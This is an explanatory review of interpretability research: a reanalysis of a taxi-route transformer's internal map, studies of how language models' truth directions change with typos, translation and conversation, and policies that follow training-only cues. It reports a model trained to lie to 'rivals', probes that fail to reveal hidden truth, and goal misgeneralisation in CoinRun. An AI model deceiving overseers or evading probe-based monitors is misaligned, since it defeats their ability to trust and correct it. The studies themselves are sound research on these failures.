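The errors clustered late in long rides. States at least 60 moves into a ride, with at least 20 moves still to go, made up only 0.1% of states in rides like the training ones. In the new rides, they made up 5.4% of states and produced 57.4% of the illegal turns, a rate per state about 24 times as high as in the other states.

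The position signal, the amount of activation along the true intersection's direction, is weaker when the destination is further away. It normally strengthens as a ride goes on, but it drops sharply late in a ride with a distant destination. Noise along the other intersections' directions grows with the number of moves.

The researchers then changed only the destination in 800 partial rides, from a place one to five moves from the taxi to one 30 to 69 moves away. The signal weakened in 86.5% of cases even though the taxi was still at the same intersection, so the signal is an unstable representation in the sense used here. Changing the destination also changes how probable the route is, so distance may not be the only cause. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network learned this adjustment, but its purpose is unclear.

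A weak signal is dangerous because the network stores the intersections in superposition, so their directions overlap. There are 4,516 intersection directions, but 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variation, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°. As with the red light and the shop sign, if the true intersection has signal s, its reading before noise is higher than that of a neighbour at cosine c by (1 − c)s. A weaker signal therefore leaves a smaller margin, which noise can more easily reverse.

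In one repair, Beckmann and colleagues raised weak signals to a strength of 509. At that strength, the true intersection leads a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.65 by 178, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.38 by 316. At 244, a typical strength just before one kind of illegal turn, the leads are only 85 and 151, so less noise can put any of thousands of other intersections ahead. If that happens, the network favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of those may be illegal at the taxi's actual location.

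The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what the activations showed just before each one. They also removed the noise while preserving the true signal, and measured how much the probability of an illegal turn fell.

| Failure | Share of illegal turns | State of the position representation | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is very weak, and the strongest competitor barely overlaps with it | 63% |
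| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly overlapping intersection becomes strongest and shares few legal moves with the true one | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is still strongest, but others add enough support to an illegal move | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop is active late in the ride, and noise is unusually high | 74% |

Most of the other illegal turns happened by chance. The network samples each turn from its probabilities, so it occasionally takes an illegal turn to which it assigned almost no probability. The boundaries between the error types depend on thresholds. For example, an error counts as full corruption rather than a fatal slip when the cosine between the winning intersection and the true one is 0.2 or less.

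Anyone who monitors a policy with a probe would miss silent slips. The probe reads only the strongest direction in the representation, so it would still give the right intersection, but the choice of turn also depends on the other directions.

Weak signals and noise can cause the errors. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had the right position, it made illegal turns. In another experiment, they pushed 400 healthy states towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the strongest setting, the top move became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a push in a random direction. Every illegal move produced by the push towards a wrong intersection would have been legal at that intersection.

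Interference between intersections explains give-up slips less well, and something else seems to contribute. Removing the stop signal hardly changed the probability of an illegal turn. Reducing the unusually large activations outside the position and stop signals lowered that probability by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits did, although the noise in the position signal stayed high.

### Why most slips are harmless

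The network can mistake its position and still take a legal turn, because it tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows. If the taxi is at an intersection that allows north and east, the strongest competing intersection is likely to allow both too.

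The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. This figure is somewhat inflated because each group's average included the intersection being tested. In 61% of cases, the nearest neighbour had exactly the same legal moves. If the layout were unrelated to legal moves, fewer than 10% would match, because the most common set covers only 9.6% of intersections.

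In harmless slips, the wrong intersection had a median cosine of 0.65 with the true one, and at the median it shared all of its legal moves. In fatal slips, the median cosine was 0.38 and only a third of the legal moves were shared. As the signal for the true intersection weakens, the intersections most similar to it are the first to exceed that signal, and they are the least likely to make the taxi turn illegally. Less similar intersections can exceed it only when the signal is weaker or the noise is stronger.

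The network can also recover from a harmless slip, because on the next move it can use the correct positions stored before the slip. It named the wrong intersection on 1.52% of steps in these rides, and in 67.8% of cases it was right again within five moves. If slips were independent, about 60% of rides lasting 60 moves would contain at least one, yet only 8.5% of rides left the map. Slips probably cluster, which would make the true share lower than 60%, but most slips clearly do not end in an illegal turn.

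Packing may arise from the order in which the network learns. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, after 1,500 updates the intersection averages already gave the exact legal moves for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections were readable on at least 90% of visits. The network seems to have learned to distinguish kinds of intersections before it learned to distinguish individual ones.

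### Reinforcing the true position

If the map is accurate and the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should improve the rides. Beckmann and colleagues followed each ride on the real map and added the correct intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with only legal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
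| Adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair cut the number of rides with illegal turns by about two thirds, which is strong evidence that the later layers can still use the map when they get a clear position. It helped less on detours, where about three quarters of the failures remained. A real taxi couldn't use the repair without another source of location, because the researchers supplied the correct position at every step.

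Early stops and noise help explain the remaining failures, but they don't account for all of them. In a separate run of 10,000 rides with detours, 25.6% ended in an illegal turn and another 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. Better knowledge of the current intersection may do little to stop a ride from ending too early. Reinforcement also leaves the noise in place, and full corruption accounted for 49% of the illegal turns on detours.

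A single detour does not seem to disrupt the network, since the position signal changed about as much after a forced turn as after a turn the network chose. But a long series of forced turns keeps the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride and takes it along a very improbable route, and both conditions are associated with a weak signal.

The two studies' success rates on detours agree within sampling error. Vafa and colleagues report 66% with a standard error of 5 points, which implies only about 100 rides. Beckmann and colleagues got 63.1% on 1,000 rides with the original code and 63.6% in their larger run.

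### What the earlier tests measured

The reanalysis by Beckmann and colleagues changes how to interpret a failed compression test. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations encoded the correct intersection for both routes where the routes met. The network therefore represented both taxis as being in the same place, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

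They confirmed this by keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed and changing only the destination. Of these pairs, 59 passed when the destination was one to four moves away, but only 10 passed when it was at least 61 moves away.

The scoring rule is part of the reason. Continuations to the nearest destinations had a median of 17 moves, so 30 of them contain about 510 chances to fail. For the farthest destinations, the median was 85 moves, which gives about 2,550 chances. But if the failure rate per move had stayed the same, about 92% of the farthest pairs would still have passed, and only 17% did. Individual moves must also have become harder, which fits the weakening position signal.

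A high compression score can be just as misleading. After 200 training updates, the smaller network scored 0.404, but only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the map. The network can produce the same continuations after two routes because it is equally wrong after both.

The map of impossible streets is also worth re-examining. The control that Vafa and colleagues used for random errors changed one turn and left the rest of the ride correct. A network that has lost its position might then make several turns that suit another part of the city, and the reconstruction would have to add nonexistent streets to fit them. The control therefore makes isolated errors an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a good map combined with a lost position. Redrawing the map from rides generated with the position reinforced would test this directly.

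Illegal turns also occurred in fewer rides than the original error rate might suggest. Vafa and colleagues counted about 20% of the random-walk network's rides for the map as invalid, while Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides. The larger figure probably includes rides that stayed on real streets but never reached their destination, since 19% of the rides in the reanalysis did not arrive.

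### The shortest-path networks

The argument so far that the map is accurate applies to one network. Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on both shortest-path networks and on two smaller networks trained on random walks. One of the smaller networks was also trained to predict its own next internal state.

| Network | Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Next intersection read by probe | Rides with only legal turns | Adversarial detours completed |
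|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, predicting next state | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The shortest-path networks have a usable compass, with steering errors of 23° to 26°, but little sign of a detailed map. The 12.7% seems hard to reconcile with the 0.91 that Vafa and colleagues' probe scored on the same network. The reading method explains at least part of the difference. In a separate experiment on that network, a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, while the averages did so 53.9% of the time. But teleporting worked only 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the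 averages. The network contains information about the position, but there is much less evidence that it acts on that information.

A network that has seen only efficient routes may reject a legal turn because it leads away from the destination, even if the network's map includes the street. This could lower its distinction recall and its score for legal moves. It does not explain the failure on detours, where the network had to find a route onward from a real intersection and almost never did.

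The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had a far worse map than the large random-walk network, even though it was the same size and processed more text. It processed about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times. Vafa's explanation, in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, is that random Othello players make the bad moves that champions avoid, and so show a network more of what is possible.

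Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello between a network trained on championship games and one trained on random games. Their compression scores were 0.00 and 0.98, respectively. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, 5% of the championship network's games were valid, compared with 97% of the random-game network's.

The differences among the random-walk networks are harder to interpret. The small ones navigate better than the large one, though their maps are no better overall and teleportation works less often. They slip on 0.56% of steps without the extra objective of predicting the next state and 0.24% with it, compared with 1.52% for the large network. But they went through the training data six times and the large one only once, so their size may not be the reason. Comparing the two small networks with each other is fairer because they had equal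 training budgets. Predicting the next state more than halved the slips and improved the reading of streets, but added only about one percentage point to detour success.

### A good map and a bad driver

Vafa and colleagues defined map recovery by a network's outputs, so a network recovers the map if the routes it accepts are exactly the legal ones. The random-walk network fails this test. The reanalysis overturns the inference that this network's bad routes must come from an incoherent internal map. It does not change the test result or the finding that all these networks are fragile.

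The original conclusion about the shortest-path networks seems correct for their internal representations as well as their outputs. It would be a mistake to defend these networks with evidence from the random-walk network. It was also a mistake to diagnose the random-walk network from its outputs alone.

Vafa still held the broader view in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), where he argued that the world models of AI systems often prove incoherent when examined closely. He and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to the September 2026 reanalysis by early October.

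How to fix a network depends on why it fails. The shortest-path networks need training routes that cover the rest of the city. The random-walk network already represents most of the streets, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest training it on long rides to distant destinations, which it almost never saw.

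## How language models' representation of truth changes with wording and conversation

A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. In an agent built on one, some tokens form commands, such as a web search or a payment. Whether a command is sensible often depends on whether a statement such as "the invoice is unpaid" is true, so a stable representation of truth would help the policy.

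### What a truth probe reads

To look for such a representation, researchers give a model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the last token. They then train a linear probe, whose weights give the truth direction. They usually measure its success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one.

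A probe could get a high AUC from patterns in the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this for the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. A classifier given only the words scored close to 0.5 on most of the datasets. It scored 0.50 when trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The published probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test, so they were using more than surface wording.

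The layer a truth probe is trained on affects what it detects. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") was close to 0. This would happen if the early layers encoded whether a city and a country belong together but did not yet account for the "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers. A truth direction that seems to reverse may therefore just have been taken from too early a layer.

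### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements stay separable when the wording changes. They used four datasets and ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The True-False dataset consists of simple statements. They built the other three by joining questions to candidate answers from MMLU (school and professional subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

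The researchers altered the text by adding up to five typos, inserting stray punctuation as often as every five characters, rearranging sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped the labels to match.

Two of their three methods read activations, one with a linear probe and the other with a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses only the model's output. Its prompt contains six worked examples and a question about whether a statement is correct, and the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer letters.

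To put such different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unexpected each text was to the model. For a text of N tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where uᵢ is the i-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Perplexity stands in for distance from the training data, which most developers do not publish. OLMo's developers do, and across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

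Each version of a dataset gives one point, with its average perplexity on one axis and the probe's AUC on the other. The slope of a line through the points measures fragility, and a more negative slope means separability falls faster as text becomes less familiar.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The slopes were about −0.45 for both activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). The neural-network probe started between 0.75 and 0.98 on the four datasets and declined on all of them. Its slopes for a selection of models were:

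| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth degrade in every model, but the Gemma 3 slopes are mostly close to zero. A flat slope can mean that the representation is robust or that the probe had little accuracy to lose. The researchers left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its probe started at only 0.59 and had little accuracy to lose.

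The largest Llama model looks the most fragile, which is surprising because its probe had the best starting score on True-False (0.98, compared with 0.96 for 8B and 0.94 for 3B). But its answers look the least fragile of the three, with the slope for P(True) on the same dataset improving from −0.71 at 3B to −0.64 at 8B and −0.37 at 70B.

The method may exaggerate the 70B model's fragility. Haller and colleagues probed six layers of each large model. In the 80-layer network, four of these were among the first 28 and two were within eight of the end, so they didn't probe the middle layers, where truth directions may generalise best. The slope of AUC against perplexity also depends on how far perplexity rises. If altered text raises a larger model's perplexity less, the same fall in AUC produces a steeper slope. Standardizing the slopes might remove this problem. Haller and colleagues describe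 theirs as standardized, but several are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardized slope with a single predictor.

The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. With Llama 3.1 8B, world history had a slope of −2.04 and sociology −0.57, although both started with an AUC of at least 0.80. The history questions were about ten times as long and had roughly half the perplexity, so their format may partly explain the steeper slope.

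Haller and colleagues repeated the test on only those MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording. The AUC was higher than for all questions, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. A correct answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the representation behind it will hold up when the question is reworded.

Translation reduced the AUC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the drop. A model may have learned a fact less well in French, or the translation software may have distorted it. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other alterations are artificial. Few users, for example, put a punctuation mark after every fifth character.

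### Why retraining the probe matters

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so the probe could have found the truth direction even if typos had rotated it. A frozen probe, trained on the original text and left unchanged, would have failed in that case. A lower AUC after retraining therefore means that true and false statements had become harder to separate at that layer.

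To see how much harder, suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements follow normal curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.96 corresponds to d ≈ 2.5, and halving d reduces the AUC to 0.81. The car's "red" signal weakens in the same way at dusk, though the experiments do not show whether true and false statements moved closer together or the noise grew.

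Earlier researchers found that truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did just as well on negated statements, so the earlier failure came from keeping the probes frozen rather than from the models' representations.

Frozen probes can also fail on paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty" direction on TruthfulQA questions in five models. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. A milder change did less damage in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where a probe for correct answers lost 7.2% when phrases such as "Simply put" preceded the answer, even though the test questions were also new. Neither result shows how much a retrained probe would have recovered.

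Retraining the probes could also have missed facts that were still readable at another layer, because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. They did not edit activations, so the representation may not affect the model's answers. P(True) fell along with probe performance for most models, which suggests that the answers get worse as well but does not show that the weaker representation caused the worse answers.

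### Conversations that reverse the direction

The preceding conversation can also change a model's representation of truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) by keeping the questions the same and changing the conversation before them. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the factual answer, and gave the model each question with both answers. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the answer token.

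A linear probe trained on generic questions scored how factual each answer looked. To compare the factual answer a⁺ with the false answer a⁻, Lampinen and colleagues added up the differences over all questions:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score. Suppose that the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5. A shift that makes both answers look less factual by the same amount has no effect.

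The researchers first described a limitation of their method. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative for a probe trained on questions with no earlier conversation. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer expected of the model, which is usually the factual one. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

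For the main experiments, they therefore trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the generic questions. The factual answer is the expected one only in the ordinary versions, so a probe that detects only the expected answer will fail on the opposite-day versions.

They then inserted two conversations that did not come from Gemma, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The result was much the same when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

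The model's own answers changed as well. The table shows how often they were factually correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
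| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The "factual" answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues included the conversation about chakras partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

The margin can reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, it swung back and forth as the model took each side. When the chakras conversation was extended with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back towards the correct answers but remained below zero.

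Stories changed the model's representations much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model appeared to have written, had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had somewhat more. This suggests that the effect depends partly on whether the model appears to be speaking for itself, not on content alone. However, with only two stories, other differences between the texts could explain the result.

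The effect was weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, possibly because it makes less use of a long conversation. A Qwen3 model showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly for the researchers to test the other effects.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether an intervention keeps its effect as a conversation develops. Just before the model answered, they edited its activations along a direction that predicted "Yes". The edit made "Yes" more likely, as intended, when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same edit made "No" more likely for questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, its effect did not reverse. An edit that works at the start of a conversation can therefore push the policy towards the opposite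 action later.

The steering experiment does not establish that the model uses the factuality representation described earlier, because the researchers edited a different representation, from before the answer. They had measured the factuality representation after the answer, when it could no longer affect the choice between "Yes" and "No".

### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar names

A reversal like this might depend on how familiar the surrounding claims are. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. The familiar ones came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The unfamiliar ones used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

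The P-StaT method counts how many true statements a model stops classifying as true. In the behavioural version, the model reads 100 fictional or invented statements, then classifies a real one as true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of statements that the model first classified as true but no longer does. The tests covered 21 open models and used statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions.

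In the other version, they trained a linear probe on activations, then retrained it with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as "true". As a control, they added random vectors and labelled those "true" instead. The next table gives the median retraction rate across models for the answers, while the probe columns pool the counts from all 21 models.

| Statements added or relabelled | Cities, answers | Cities, probe | Definitions, answers | Definitions, probe |
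|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, modelled on real names | 51% | 0.8% | 49% | 5.1% |
| Invented, modelled on fictional names | 53% | 0.9% | 67% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 27% | 2.2% | 34% | 5.1% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 1.8% | 29% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | not applicable | 1.9% | not applicable | 4.8% |

The models' answers were unstable, especially after invented statements. But a change from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction, and a hundred sentences about places that don't exist may make "neither" look like the appropriate reply. The result does not show that a model started calling true statements false.

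The retraction counts give little support to Dies and colleagues' description of the probe results as broadly aligned with the answers. Random vectors caused about as many retractions as the meaningful statements, and for cities, fictional statements caused more retractions than invented ones. More importantly, relabelling did not change the activations for any real statement. The probe test measures how a classifier responds to new training labels, so it cannot show whether the model's representation is stable.

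A second type of probe draws its truth direction between the average of the true activations and the average of the false ones. Adding the random vectors to the "true" group made this probe stop classifying 40% of the true city statements and 79% of the true definitions as true, although nothing in the models had changed. Dies and colleagues also attribute this result to the probe. Testing the representation itself would require recording activations for the real statements after the model had read the hundred invented ones.

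### Lost knowledge, a new role or the wrong label

If a truth direction weakens or reverses, the model may have lost access to the fact or be playing a different role, or the direction may never have represented truth.

A conversation does not change the model's weights, so it cannot permanently erase knowledge, but it could still prevent the model from retrieving a fact. Failed retrieval explains the effects of typos and translation fairly well, because retrained probes and P(True) both get worse. It explains the effects of conversations less well, because generic facts remain readable and the relevant margin can move back after one exchange.

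The score of 0% on chakras is well below the roughly 50% that guessing on balanced questions would give, but it doesn't prove that the model still represented which claims were false. A model that always gave the answer that fit the character it was playing would score 0% either way. The negative margin is ambiguous for the same reason. It shows that the two answers remain separated, but that could be only because one fits the character and the other doesn't.

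Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-playing explanation. The swings during the scripted argument and the weaker effect of stories support it. The similarity between replayed conversations and Gemma's own also supports it, because role-playing requires only a transcript in which the model appears to have taken the role.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily researchers can misidentify what a probe detects. In his game, a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one.

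Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies then had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, averaged over three training runs. The required answer with rivals is the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

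The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt. The experiment still shows that a probe's AUC can be far below chance even when the fact is perfectly readable.

Retraining a probe can create the same confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. Under one instruction, a probe retrained on trials with allies scored 0.080 on trials with rivals, while a frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes scored perfectly on trials with allies. Haller and colleagues avoided this particular problem because they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, with no instruction to deceive.

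The opposite-day control similarly separates truth from the expected answer, but a probe that passes it could still be tracking what the character being played believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so the character's beliefs match the truth in both sets of training questions. They differ only when the character sincerely holds false views, as in the chakras conversation, and there the probe would reverse. To find out whether the model also represents the real answer, one could train a probe on several deluded characters, with the answers labeled by the facts, and test it on a new character.

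Other work suggests there is no single truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found general directions alongside others that work only for one kind of truth, such as ethical or fictional. The similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's statements (R² = 0.98). In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh (2026) compared the vector separating true from false statements with and without added context. Context usually lengthened the vector, which improved separation, but it also changed the vector's direction. A frozen probe could therefore fail even though the statements had become easier to tell apart.

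Typos and translation seem to weaken the representation of truth itself, at least at the layers tested. The effects of conversation are better explained by a change of role combined with a probe trained on too simple a label.

### Whether a truth direction is a belief

Researchers disagree about whether to call these readings beliefs. Dies and colleagues use the word "belief" for both a model's answers and a probe's classifications. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to talk about roles, because a reading that changes with each side of an argument doesn't behave like a settled belief. Jayabahu claims only that the true bit can be decoded.

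*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It defines an internal belief as an estimate that a linear probe can read from the representation feeding into the choice of action, without requiring the model to use that estimate. It argues for linear probes because the final layer computes token scores linearly, so information can affect the choice at that point only if it is linearly available.

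However, a fact can be linearly readable without affecting the model's answer, for instance if the final layer's weights for "Yes" and "No" are both at right angles to the truth direction. Earlier layers also process information nonlinearly, so a fact could affect the answer without being linearly readable at the layer under study.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a "belief". Many truth probes have found beliefs if the term covers any accurate internal estimate, but the evidence is much weaker if a belief must also guide action and survive a change of wording. Haller and colleagues found that the estimates often degrade when the wording changes, and the three main studies did not test whether the truth directions they measured guide the model's answers.

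### Evidence from agents

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a reversed or weakened truth direction changes a language-model agent's decisions. The closest work concerns a simpler fact, whether the agent needs a tool.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could read from an agent's hidden states whether a tool call was needed, even when the agent failed to act on that information. Using the probe's prediction to write the start of the agent's response gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of tool calls than either prompting the agent directly or having it reason first.

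*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction in the model's activations that causally affects whether it calls a tool. The long instructions around a request push the model towards calling a tool, but the meaning of the request can suppress that tendency. The direction has this effect across different tools and subjects. However, it represents a decision to act, not the truth of a statement on which the decision depends.

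Haller, Lampinen, Dies and Jayabahu all studied models released in 2025 or earlier, and only open ones, because probing requires access to activations. Their results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026, especially since larger models showed larger changes in both Haller's probes and Lampinen's conversations.

The missing experiment could be fairly simple. An agent that pays invoices could read a record showing that an invoice is settled, then have a long conversation in which it plays a character who insists it isn't. If the agent's internal direction for "settled" reversed and it paid again, researchers could restore the direction just before the payment to see whether the reversal had caused the mistake.

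## Policies that follow cues which hold only in training

A policy can fail in new conditions even if its internal representations are accurate and stable, because it may act on the wrong one. Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands 30 cm from the arm's base. The network can read the cup's position, v, from the camera image, or it can memorise the usual position, p = 30. If it gives memory a weight of w, the arm reaches for

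x = w·p + (1 − w)·v.

In the demonstrations, v equals p, so the arm finds the cup whatever the value of w, and training does not favour looking over remembering. If someone then moves the cup by 10 cm, the arm misses by 10w cm.

A little variety in the demonstrations barely helps to prevent reliance on memory. If the cup's position varies around 30 cm with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 cm, an arm that relies wholly on memory (w = 1) still comes within 2 cm of the cup about 95% of the time, which may be close enough for the gripper. The average squared error from relying on memory is w²σ², so for the same w, raising the standard deviation from 1 cm to 10 cm makes this error a hundred times as large.

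### A coin and a brake light

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles and enemies. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common.

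The agent's representation of the coin may have been unstable as well as unused. In ordinary levels, one feature in a similar agent's network seemed to detect coins. When the researchers moved the coin and repeated the analysis, coin detection seemed to be split among several features, some of which also responded to saw blades or coloured ground. The researchers called these results inconclusive.

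Causal confusion is a related problem in policies that learn by copying. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers brake for many camera frames in a row, so in recordings of a human driver the light predicts braking in the next frame almost perfectly. A network that copies the driver can learn to brake when the light is on and respond little to a pedestrian in the road. Once the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

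In CoinRun, the failure appeared only after someone moved the coin. A driving policy trained to imitate a human can fail even on the roads in its training recordings, because the dashboard light it learned to follow depended on the actions of the human, who is no longer driving. Hiding the dashboard from the network could improve its driving, even though the network would have less information.

### Seven changes to a familiar table

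Robot arms offer the best-documented examples, largely because so many researchers use the same simulated benchmark, LIBERO. In LIBERO, an arm follows a written instruction to move household objects on and around a table. The four main suites have ten tasks each. The Object suite varies the object to pick up, the Spatial suite varies its location, the Goal suite varies the task within one scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

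In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, rewrote the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the background textures, added image noise such as blur, or changed the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models, and its last row gives the average losses across all ten.

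| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
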